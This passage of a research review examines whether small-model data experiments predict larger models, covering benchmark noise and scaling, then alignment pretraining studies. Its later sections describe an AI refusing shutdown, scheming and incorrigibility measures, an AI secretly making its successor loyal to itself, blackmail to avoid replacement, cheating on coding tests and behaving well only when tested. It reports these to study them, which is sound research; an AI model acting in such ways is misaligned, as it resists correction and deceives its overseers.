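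Other results suggest that some jumps are real:

- *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. No choice of metric removes that limit.
- The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that identical training runs with different random seeds can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. A single run per recipe could then credit the data with what was really luck.
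- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found several continuous measures jumping together. This supports the existence of abrupt changes, but since they occurred in small models, it doesn't show that such changes require a large one.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a proposal to define emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. Under this definition, an ability emerges once loss falls below some threshold. A developer might then be able to find the threshold by training a modestly sized model for longer. The definition is less useful for comparing data recipes, because a new recipe can change the loss without changing the ability.

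Smooth measures help only when the developer knows in advance what to measure. That is easy for addition, where each digit has a correct value, but much harder for a harmful behaviour that nobody has yet seen. In practice, the all-or-nothing result can also matter more. If an agent must complete 50 steps without an error, 90% reliability per step gives a success rate of about 0.5%, and 99% gives about 61%. The agent may therefore go from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not, even if the underlying skill improves smoothly.

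### Why inverse scaling is not a reversal

Inverse scaling describes how one behaviour changes with model size. Finding out whether the effect of a data intervention reverses requires comparing two recipes at each size. Either can happen without the other, as these invented rates of false answers show.

| Case | Recipe | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse scaling, no reversal | Unfiltered | 20% | 40% |
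| | Filtered | 15% | 25% |
| Reversal, no inverse scaling | Unfiltered | 40% | 20% |
| | Filtered | 30% | 25% |

In the first case, larger models give more false answers with either recipe, but the filter helps at both sizes, and its benefit grows from 5 points to 15. In the second, larger models improve with either recipe, but the filter helps the small model and harms the large one. The TruthfulQA and sycophancy studies measured roughly one row of this table, so they can't establish whether the effect of a data intervention reverses in larger models.

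The trend in a behaviour across model sizes provides indirect evidence about the effect of filtering when the behaviour comes from the data that the developer wants to change. If larger models repeat misconceptions because they learn them better from the web, removing pages that contain them should help larger models more. A small model might show no gain in truthfulness and a slight loss of general knowledge, so the developer would reject a filter that would help the large model. If the behaviour comes from a misleading prompt instead, its trend is a poor guide to what a filter would do.

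### How a source can go unlearned

Experiments that directly change the data provide stronger evidence. Gu and colleagues' smallest models memorised almost none of the invented biographies in their training data. The team found that the biographies' share of the mixture also has a critical value. With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing at shares of 10% to 25%, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. With four times as many biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% at a 40% share. The team saw similar transitions in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

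These jumps also appeared in the loss on held-out biographies, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them. The researchers found a similar threshold for a math skill, as well as for facts, when they mixed in exercises on calculating the slope of a line.

Their explanation compares what a model gains by spending a little more capacity on each source. If the loss on web text falls as A × M^(−α), where M is capacity, then the gain from one more unit is A × α × M^(−α−1), which shrinks as the model grows. The gain from memorising a fact depends mainly on how often the fact appears in training. The best use of capacity is therefore to learn only web text until its gain drops to the level of the facts. Setting the two gains equal gives the critical frequency of a fact:

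critical frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The team estimated α as 0.283 from the loss on web text, so the predicted exponent was 1.283, but the measured exponent was 1.152. At that exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often. If a developer removes 90% of the mentions of a fact that a model could only just learn, a model about 7.4 times as large would still learn it.

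The theory also predicts a true reversal, in which discarding data helps a small model but hurts a larger one. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture containing 1.28 million biographies, at a share low enough to preserve its general abilities, and it recalled almost none of them. When they randomly discarded half of the biographies but kept the share the same, each remaining biography appeared twice as often, and the model recalled about 37% of the original facts. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, recall was near zero. Discarding half would hurt a model large enough to learn the full set, because half of the facts would be missing from its training data.

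They didn't demonstrate that loss in a larger model. Their subsampling tests stopped at 1 billion parameters, where discarding data still helped, but they had also doubled the number of biographies for that test. Real sources are also less uniform than invented biographies. Wikipedia, for example, mixes common and rare facts of varying difficulty, so the thresholds would be spread out and the overall curve could look smooth. The team did find that larger models in three open families, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, generally learned facts of lower popularity, roughly as the formula predicts.

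### Which documents influence a large model

Larger models may also learn a behaviour from different documents than smaller models do. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how much each training passage contributed to a given output in models from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of that output would change if training included one more copy of a passage. The method avoids retraining by combining the direction in which the passage pushes the parameters, the direction that makes the output more likely, and the curvature of the loss around the trained model.

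In one test, the output was a response in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down and expressed a wish to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential passages were related to it only by a few shared words, such as "continue existing" in an article about Israeli politics. For the largest, the top passages included a scene from a novel in which a computer named Hal seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. These passages had few words in common with the output but shared its theme.

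The same shift appeared in other areas. For a school arithmetic problem about selling clips, the smallest model's most influential passages included a legal text about clips on an elevator cable, while the largest model's included worked mathematics. When the researchers translated two English prompts into Korean and Turkish, the influential English passages had almost no effect on the translations in the smallest model but a growing effect in larger ones. Simple facts were an exception, because even the smallest model drew on passages that contained the right information.

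If this pattern holds generally, a keyword filter could work for a small model and fail for a large one. Deleting every page with the phrase "continue existing" would remove the small model's main sources but leave the desert story. Adding documents could fail for a small model and work for a large one, because the large model might apply their theme in situations that share none of their wording.

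The study did not retrain any models to test such interventions. Influence functions estimate the effect of a tiny change, whereas a data recipe can change billions of tokens. The effects of single passages were also small. An influence of 1 would multiply the probability of an output by about 2.7, and values above 0.1 were rare. The researchers searched only part of the training data and used only pretrained models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's parameters doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour.

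### Risk behaviours that diverge with compute

Held and colleagues studied whether scale affects some behaviours more than others. They trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, 85 on each of three text collections. Their relative scaling law tracks the ratio of the error on one test to the error on another:

ratio = γ × F^Δβ

Here F is training compute, γ sets the starting gap, and Δβ is the difference in how fast the two errors fall. If Δβ is 0.01, each tenfold increase in compute raises the ratio by 2.3%.

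The order of two groups can change even within this narrow range. In models trained on CommonPile, a collection of openly licensed text, the loss was at first higher on Singaporean English than on Nigerian English, but this reversed at about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. Model size seems to have caused such shifts. When the researchers gave a 40-million-parameter model more training tokens, it improved on every variety of English and the gaps between them stayed almost the same.

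They then used the questions from Perez and colleagues to measure the probability that models assigned to answers matching a risky behaviour. Answers favouring self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence became more likely as compute increased, but answers favouring scheming (secretly working against human control) or incorrigibility (resisting correction) mostly did not.

| Training text | Scheming, change per tenfold compute | Incorrigibility, change per tenfold compute |
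|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 points | −0.03 points |
| DCLM | −0.06 points | −0.29 points |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 points | −0.39 points |

These changes are tiny, and the questions test which statements a base model assigns high probability, not what an agent would do. The largest runs used about a ten-thousandth of the compute of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They also fall in the range where models still scored at chance on the betting task, so the lack of a trend here is weak evidence that scheming stays flat in larger models. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the Anthropic study, reported that most of its measures of concerning behavior generally rose with the size of the pretrained model and with further reinforcement learning.

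The trends also depended on the choice of text. The gap between the two groups of risks was mild with CommonPile, while in the two web-based collections the risks tied to capability and influence rose much faster. A developer who compared the collections only at 10^18 FLOP would miss this difference in slope. The difference doesn't establish a reversal, but Held and colleagues have released all 255 models, so others can look for one up to 10^20 FLOP.

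## How often small tests pick wrongly, and how far the evidence reaches

When a data recipe wins in small models and loses in large ones, the two recipes' performance curves may have crossed. The winner can also change because the recipes are nearly equal and chance decides each comparison, or because the benchmark is not sensitive enough to separate them. In DataDecide, the rankings at 150 million and 1 billion parameters disagreed on about 20% of recipe pairs, but nobody has established how many of those disagreements were true crossovers.

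### What noise alone can do

Suppose recipe A is truly 1 point better than recipe B at every model size, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, as they did for some recipes in DataDecide. If a developer trains n models on each recipe and compares the averages, the standard error of the difference is

standard error = 2 × √(2/n)

With three seeds per recipe, the standard error of the measured difference is about 1.6 points, which is larger than the true gap. The developer would need 32 seeds per recipe for the true gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Even then, the measured difference would pass that threshold only about half the time. Passing it 80% of the time would take about 63 seeds per recipe.

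The table repeats the calculation for other gaps. The last three columns assume three seeds per recipe at each model size and a gap that is the same at every size, so every disagreement between small and large runs is a false alarm.

| True gap (points) | Seeds per recipe for two standard errors | Chance of picking the wrong recipe | Chance that small and large runs disagree | Average loss from wrong picks (points) |
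|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 38% | 47% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 32 | 27% | 39% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 8 | 11% | 20% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.03 |

Most real comparisons are less noisy than this, because developers average several benchmarks. If the noise on ten benchmarks were independent, averaging them would cut the standard deviation from 2 points to about 0.6, and three or four seeds would give the same precision as 32 seeds on one benchmark. But a lucky seed may raise scores on several benchmarks at once, so the number of seeds needed is probably between those two.

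Loss varies less between seeds. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 between seeds, so a single run per recipe would be enough to detect a gap of 0.05. But the two tuned mixtures that swapped ranks in the AutoScale experiments differed by only 0.004, or half a standard deviation. As in the example above, confirming a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 32 seeds per mixture.

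Repeating runs with different random seeds shows that some effects are small enough to be noise and others are not. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a first stage of training on artificial languages helps a 3-billion-parameter model. Across three seeds, the effect of this stage on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, but every seed produced large gains on two other benchmarks. In single runs, the grammar effect also changed sign between data mixtures and model sizes, which seed variation alone could explain. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web pages, using five seeds each on 400-million-parameter models, the smallest in the study. The worst run on one corpus beat the best run on the other. Studies commonly measure seed noise only at their smallest model size, so the noise in the large runs usually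 remains unknown.

Safety tests can be noisy too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that, on one measure of vulnerability, the seeds in pretraining and post-training together caused about as much variation as the choice among 25 data recipes.

Searching through many results makes false alarms more likely, because the most striking difference is often the one that chance inflated most. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) repeated the largest difference it had found between fine-tuning recipes. The original value was −0.062, and the two repeats gave +0.010 and −0.015. The paper estimated that a comparison of single runs can detect a difference of 0.031 if the researcher chose the comparison in advance, but that the difference must reach 0.144 if the researcher found it by searching. A reversal noticed while looking through dozens of curves therefore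 needs repeating more than one that a theory predicted.

### What wrong picks cost

The last column of the table shows the average loss, which is the chance of a wrong pick multiplied by the size of the gap. In this example it is at most 0.28 points whatever the true gap, because a wrong pick is unlikely when the gap is large and loses few points when the gap is small.

That limit applies only to errors from noise. A true crossover can lead to a much larger loss, since the gap between the recipes may keep widening as the model grows. The calculation also covers only a choice between two recipes and weights every point equally. For a safety measure, falling just below a required level could matter more than the number of points lost.

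### Which benchmarks can rank recipes

To find out which benchmarks developers can trust, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, analysed 30 benchmarks and 375 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. They defined two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over a model's last few checkpoints / average score

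Signal is how much scores differ between models trained with similar compute, and noise is how much they differ between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during a single training run. Using checkpoints avoids having to train the model again with new seeds. To check this shortcut, the team trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between those models also varied more between checkpoints. The shortcut can therefore identify noisy benchmarks, though it doesn't measure how much scores vary between seeds.

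The signal-to-noise ratio predicted decision accuracy, explaining 63% of the variation between benchmarks, but neither signal nor noise predicted it alone. The team then changed the scoring to bits per byte, which is based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. For most benchmarks, this raised both the signal-to-noise ratio and the accuracy of using 150-million-parameter models to make decisions about 1-billion-parameter models.

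| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
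| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |

On HellaSwag, the better recipe in a pair differed between the small and large models for 77 of the 300 pairs when scored by accuracy, but for only 14 when scored by bits per byte. The models and questions were the same, so most of the apparent reversals in accuracy depended on the scoring.

However, part of the improvement comes from changing the target. The last column shows how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones, but a developer usually wants to know which model will solve more problems. On the two mathematics benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues could barely beat chance at predicting accuracy, but they got more than 80% of pairs right when they used answer probabilities as both the predictor and the target.

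Heineman and colleagues also found two improvements that take little extra compute and keep the usual score. Averaging the last few checkpoints tends to raise decision accuracy slightly. Using only part of a test can also help. Ranking recipes on 16 subjects from the MMLU exam, instead of the full set, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Other researchers had found many wrong answer labels in 20 MMLU subjects, and half of those 20 were among the subjects with poor signal-to-noise ratios.

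### When the measure decides the winner

Fitted curves can warn of a crossover only if scores follow a regular curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28 (61%), scores fell, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend. Two recipes can keep their order on a task with an irregular curve, so 61% is not the rate at which small runs pick the wrong data. Still, a developer should check that a curve is regular before using it to forecast a crossover.

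The same study shows how a reversal can appear even when the models and their task scores stay the same. Researchers often compare datasets by plotting a task score against loss on some reference text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama dataset looked better than C4 when the reference text was C4, but worse when it was code in 100 programming languages. This is probably because RedPajama contains code, so models trained on it reach a low loss on code before they get good at conversation.

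Small details of a benchmark also matter. CommonsenseQA scores followed a smooth curve in one set of experiments but went up and down in another, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. One widely used version of SocialIQA had incorrect answer labels.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking almost completely. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues at Google trained eight 1-billion-parameter models, each on 100 billion tokens from a different mixture of the same seven sources (*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, 2025). The mixture with the lowest average loss on the seven sources had the lowest average score on ten benchmarks, 35.2. A mixture chosen for its loss on questions from other benchmarks had the highest loss on the sources but scored 38.2, almost the best result. All eight models were the same size, so scale does not explain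 the reversal.

How large a proxy needs to be also depends on the measure. Belenki and colleagues trained proxies on 55 mixtures and tried to predict how those mixtures would rank in 510-million-parameter models trained on 25 billion tokens. Proxies with 70 million parameters did well when the measure was loss on web text alone. They did substantially worse when they had to rank each pair of mixtures correctly on three averages at once: loss on the seven sources, loss on benchmark questions, and loss on both together.

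Part of that drop comes from the stricter test. A proxy that was right 90% of the time on each of three independent measures would be right on all three only 73% of the time. The proxies were also very small, with only 2.6 million of their 70 million parameters outside the tables that represent individual tokens. The 280-million-parameter proxies that the team eventually used had 85 million outside those tables.

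A good average can hide failures in the same way. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary learning rates, their proxies' correlations were near zero or negative on many individual text sources and benchmarks, far worse than on overall loss.

### Mathematics, code and the best few recipes

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Decouple Searching from Training* that tiny proxies often fail to identify good data for mathematics and code. They base this mainly on other teams' work. In their own experiment, which gave a different result, they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 96 mixtures for 50 billion tokens each, then measured how well much shorter runs predicted the ranking.

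| Tokens per short run | Rank correlation, general tasks | Code | Mathematics | Average of all three, best quarter of mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 4 billion | −0.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 12 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.57 |

Mathematics was the easiest to predict and general ability the hardest. The spread of scores can explain this, since larger differences are easier to distinguish from noise. Among the mixtures that the team later tested in full, average scores on general tasks ranged only from 58.1 to 59.2, while mathematics scores ranged from 9.6 to 19.3. In DataDecide, however, the small models were too weak at mathematics for their accuracy to distinguish the recipes. The team's experiment tested short training rather than small models, so the warning about tiny proxies may still be correct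 for models that can't yet solve the problems.

The last column matters more to a developer who has already discarded the poor mixtures. Among the best quarter, the short runs were much less reliable, and with 2 billion tokens they were almost no help. Some decline is inevitable because the best mixtures are more alike than the full set, but a success rate over all pairs will overstate how well small runs can choose between the best mixtures.

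Li and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models on 12 mixtures they had tested at 1.7 billion. When their published results are averaged over the three kinds of task, 53 of the 63 untied pairs of mixtures (84%) fall in the same order at both sizes. The best mixture at 1.7 billion came second at 8 billion. This agreement is encouraging, but the larger models used only about five times as much compute.

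### The distance to frontier models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer runs may be larger. However, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training.

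Public tests of data use far less compute than either figure. Magnusson and colleagues list several earlier collections of models built to compare datasets. The one with the most compute, Pythia, reaches 2 × 10^22 FLOP but covers only two datasets.

| Test | What it compares | Largest target (FLOP) | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belenki and colleagues | 55 mixtures | 8 × 10^19 | 6.5 million times as much |
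| Wang and colleagues | 23 recipes, each tuned | 1.2 × 10^20 | 4 million times |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 25 recipes | 7 × 10^20 | 700,000 times |
| Li and colleagues | 12 mixtures | 2 × 10^21 | 200,000 times |
| Pythia | 2 datasets | 2 × 10^22 | 25,000 times |
| Apple filtering study | One filter against none | 6 × 10^22 | 8,500 times |
| Heineman and colleagues | Predicted and actual scores of one model | 4 × 10^23 | 1,300 times |

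For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the figures in the last column would be a fifth as large. The last test reaches furthest, but it predicts the scores of a single 13-billion-parameter model and doesn't choose between recipes.

DataDecide's 80% success rate is for a 50-fold increase in compute. Suppose every further 50-fold increase independently reversed 20% of pairs. After two increases, the success rate would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, because pairs that never reversed and pairs that reversed twice would both be in their original order. After three, it would be 61%. Going from the 1-billion-parameter models to Grok 4 takes about three and a half 50-fold increases, so the success rate would be 59%, not much better than guessing.

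This calculation is probably too pessimistic in two respects. Some of the 20% is noise, which doesn't build up as the gap in scale grows, and two simple loss curves usually cross only once. But it could also be too optimistic, because a large run may repeat scarce data more often or give the model abilities that smaller ones lack. The 25 recipes also include some weak ones that a frontier developer would never consider. No simple rule can therefore turn the 80% figure into a success rate at the frontier.

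Larger proxies would narrow the gap in compute between the proxy and the full model. But a proxy with 2% of Grok 4's compute, which would still leave a 50-fold gap, would use 10^25 FLOP, more than 100 times the compute of the largest recipe comparison in the table.

Fitting curves doesn't remove the problem. In their later work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted loss curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and predicted losses well up to 268 million. At larger sizes, curves fitted to different samples of runs spread widely, because each sample gave a different estimate of the loss floor. They then compared two ways of arranging a model's layers. The curves predicted that the trailing arrangement would overtake the other beyond the tested sizes if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. Small runs couldn't establish which assumption was right.

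### What would settle the frequency of reversals

For varied recipes and targets below about 10^21 FLOP, using small runs to choose between two recipes gives the worse one roughly one time in five. On single benchmarks, the rate ranges from about 5% to 50%, depending on the task and the scoring. These figures count all disagreements between small and large runs, whether they come from noise or true crossovers. A rate of about 20% could come from noise alone, or from true crossovers in 10% of pairs combined with noise that reverses the result for 12%. None of the studies in the table shows how often recipes cross near the frontier, or whether safety measures reverse more or less often than loss.

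Training each recipe with more random seeds would separate the two causes, because averaging the results removes noise but not a true crossover. A useful dataset would contain about ten recipes, including several close competitors, trained at three sizes 50-fold apart in compute (4 × 10^19, 2 × 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP). Researchers would tune the learning rate for each recipe, match repetition rates across sizes, and measure answer probabilities and safety-related behaviour as well as accuracy. They could then check whether the second 50-fold step reverses the ranking of as many pairs of recipes as the first. With three seeds per recipe, the largest models would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in total, or 0.6% of the compute used for Grok 4.

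## Whether trained-in behaviour survives larger models and post-training

Safety teams want to know how a finished assistant will behave, but they usually test their data on a much smaller model with far less post-training. Researchers have tried one safety-related data intervention on both a small model and a far more capable one. An early 2026 study found that training on documents about well-behaved AI systems made a 6.9-billion-parameter model choose harmful actions much less often. OpenAI then trained the more capable model on documents from the same collection, and the benefit mostly did not appear in realistic tests.

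### A small model that reads about AI

Web text contains a lot about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on deceptive models. If most of the AI systems in this text behave badly, a model trained on it may also behave badly when told it is an AI assistant, because that is how the text usually continues.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had ordinary data. For another, a blocklist removed most text about AI, about 9% of the web data. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described aligned AI systems (ones that act as their developers intend) for one model and misaligned systems for the other. Training each model took about 2 ×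 10^22 FLOP, or 1/22,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

The researchers made the test by giving Claude Opus 4.5 articles, essays and podcast transcripts on AI safety and having it write 2,671 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the current AI's goals. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as keeping the AI running or gaining it resources.

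Other language models then wrote the training documents from these questions. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents were written as research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts and film summaries, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The researchers also had Claude write 1,503 questions from an AI safety textbook, but made no documents for these.

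The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
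| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

In the base models, the aligned documents worked almost as well on the textbook questions as on the article questions. No documents covered the textbook questions, so the model can't simply have memorised the right answer to each test question. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, about similar risks and in the same two-option format, so the textbook questions only test generalisation to cases close to the training documents. The effect of the misaligned documents didn't generalise even to these cases, and the rate on the textbook questions stayed at 40%.

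The documents seem to have had a narrow effect. When Tice and colleagues tested the base models more broadly with a personality questionnaire, they found minimal differences on the five standard traits, such as agreeableness. The aligned documents did lower some scores for manipulative and callous answers, but post-training removed most of these differences.

The baseline may also make the benefit look somewhat larger than it is. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary data had the strongest preference for one position, which would pull its rate towards 50%, although this preference was modest for most prompts. The researchers also did only one training run per data recipe, and the published error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not different random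 seeds. Chance could therefore account for the six-point rise from misaligned documents, but it is much less likely to explain the 36-point fall from aligned ones.

### What ordinary post-training changes

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Some of this data taught safe behaviour, mostly refusing users' harmful requests rather than avoiding deception or power-seeking. The model trained on aligned documents was still 25 points ahead of the one trained on ordinary data when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 22 points ahead without that instruction.

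Tice and colleagues also tested three other open models of about the same size, with the same instruction. Llama 2 chose the misaligned action 19% of the time, Olmo 3 13% and Olmo 2 8%. None had trained on the new documents, but all had trained on several times as much text as the model that chose it 34% of the time. That rate is therefore high for a model of this size, and training on the aligned documents lowered it to roughly the Olmo models' rates. The documents clearly helped a lightly trained model, but they might help a well-trained one much less.

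Training on the misaligned documents made the base model slightly worse than the baseline, but after post-training the same model was 13 points better than the baseline. A developer who tested only base models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the finished assistant. Model size did not cause this reversal, because both models had 6.9 billion parameters. Timing did matter, because models that received the documents only near the end of base training finished post-training at 42% to 43%, worse than the baseline.

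### How undesirable text can make a model easier to correct

A similar reversal had already appeared with toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, making up 0% to 25% of the total, with two seeds for each proportion. They scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100, before and after applying several methods to reduce it.

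| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes the model's internal activity as it writes, to push it away from the direction that represents toxicity. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity along a direction it shares with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also damages those concepts. With more toxic examples, toxicity gets a more separate direction. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxic text more accurately when the model's training data included 4chan.

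Strong steering, however, raised the loss on ordinary text to 3.23 in the model with 4chan data, compared with 2.88 in the clean one. Weak steering allows a fairer comparison because the two models' losses were almost equal, at 2.65 and 2.63. Steering became less effective again when 4chan data made up more than about 10% of the training data.

Tice and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that their misaligned documents may have worked in the same way, by giving post-training a clearer target. The toxicity study also used a single model size, so it doesn't show whether 10% would be a good share in a larger model. A model with more capacity might form the concept from fewer examples, in which case the best share would fall with scale.

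### The same kind of documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to repeat the result with a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025 as a small reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. It is much less capable than the best models of late 2026 but far more capable than any 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens.

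The researchers made three versions of a fully pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misaligned documents. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or strengthen the effect of the documents. The three models ended up with similar general abilities.

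As expected, on the original two-option questions, the model trained with aligned documents chose the aligned action most often, followed by the model trained without such documents and then the one trained with misaligned documents. All three chose the aligned action much more often than the smaller models had. The differences among the three were smaller than the 15 points OpenAI quotes for the earlier study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

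Results were different on seven chat evaluations, which included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in real conversations, and a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven. The model trained on aligned documents behaved better in the blackmail scenario, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well on every chat evaluation as the model trained without these documents.

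In the agentic evaluations, the models had opportunities to secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The ranking of the three models varied from test to test, and their average scores did not differ significantly. In both the chat and the agentic evaluations, further reinforcement learning changed behaviour more than the choice of documents did.

OpenAI suggests that the documents' subject may matter more than whether the AI in them behaves well, since both kinds of documents helped in chat. Training on documents about alignment failures might help a model learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. But it might also teach the model to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

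### A reversal, a vanished effect or a failure to generalise

Many things changed between the two studies besides the size of the model.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini, size not given |
| Amount of documents | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Placement | Throughout base training, as 1% of the data | After pretraining, with no other text mixed in |
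| Post-training | Conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Reasoning fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, none about safety |
| Answering | No reasoning stage | Reasoning before each answer |
| Evaluations | Two-option questions and a personality test | Two-option questions, chat and agentic tests |

The aligned documents helped on the shared questions in both studies, so their effect did not reverse. The smaller gap is weaker evidence of a shrinking effect than it seems, because a model that already behaves well has little room to improve. In the small post-trained model, the documents cut the misaligned rate from 34% to 9%, which divides the odds of a misaligned choice by about 5.2. If a larger model started at 10% and the documents divided its odds by the same factor, its rate would fall to about 2%. The gap would shrink from 25 points to 8, even though the documents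 had the same effect on the odds.

A difference in timing is enough to explain the apparent reversal with the misaligned documents. After post-training, these documents left the small model better than its baseline on the two-option questions, whereas OpenAI's model ended up worse. But when the documents came late, as they did at OpenAI, the small model also ended up worse.

There is no small-model result for chat and agentic behaviour that could have reversed or vanished. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the 6.9-billion-parameter models lacked the skills for agentic tests. OpenAI's result is best described as a failure to generalise, because the documents influenced answers to questions like those they came from but not behaviour in quite different situations. The personality results suggest that the effect was already narrow at 6.9 billion parameters.

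The smaller volume of documents is unlikely to be the cause on its own. When the small models received only about 500 million tokens of aligned documents, late in training, they still finished at 9% to 14% on the article questions, compared with 34% for the baseline. But a larger model might need more text to change its behaviour, and OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

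Reinforcement learning is a stronger candidate. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, using an invented job in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set of midtraining documents described AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. The models then trained on example decisions in which both motives led to the same crew, and were tested on cases where the motives conflicted.

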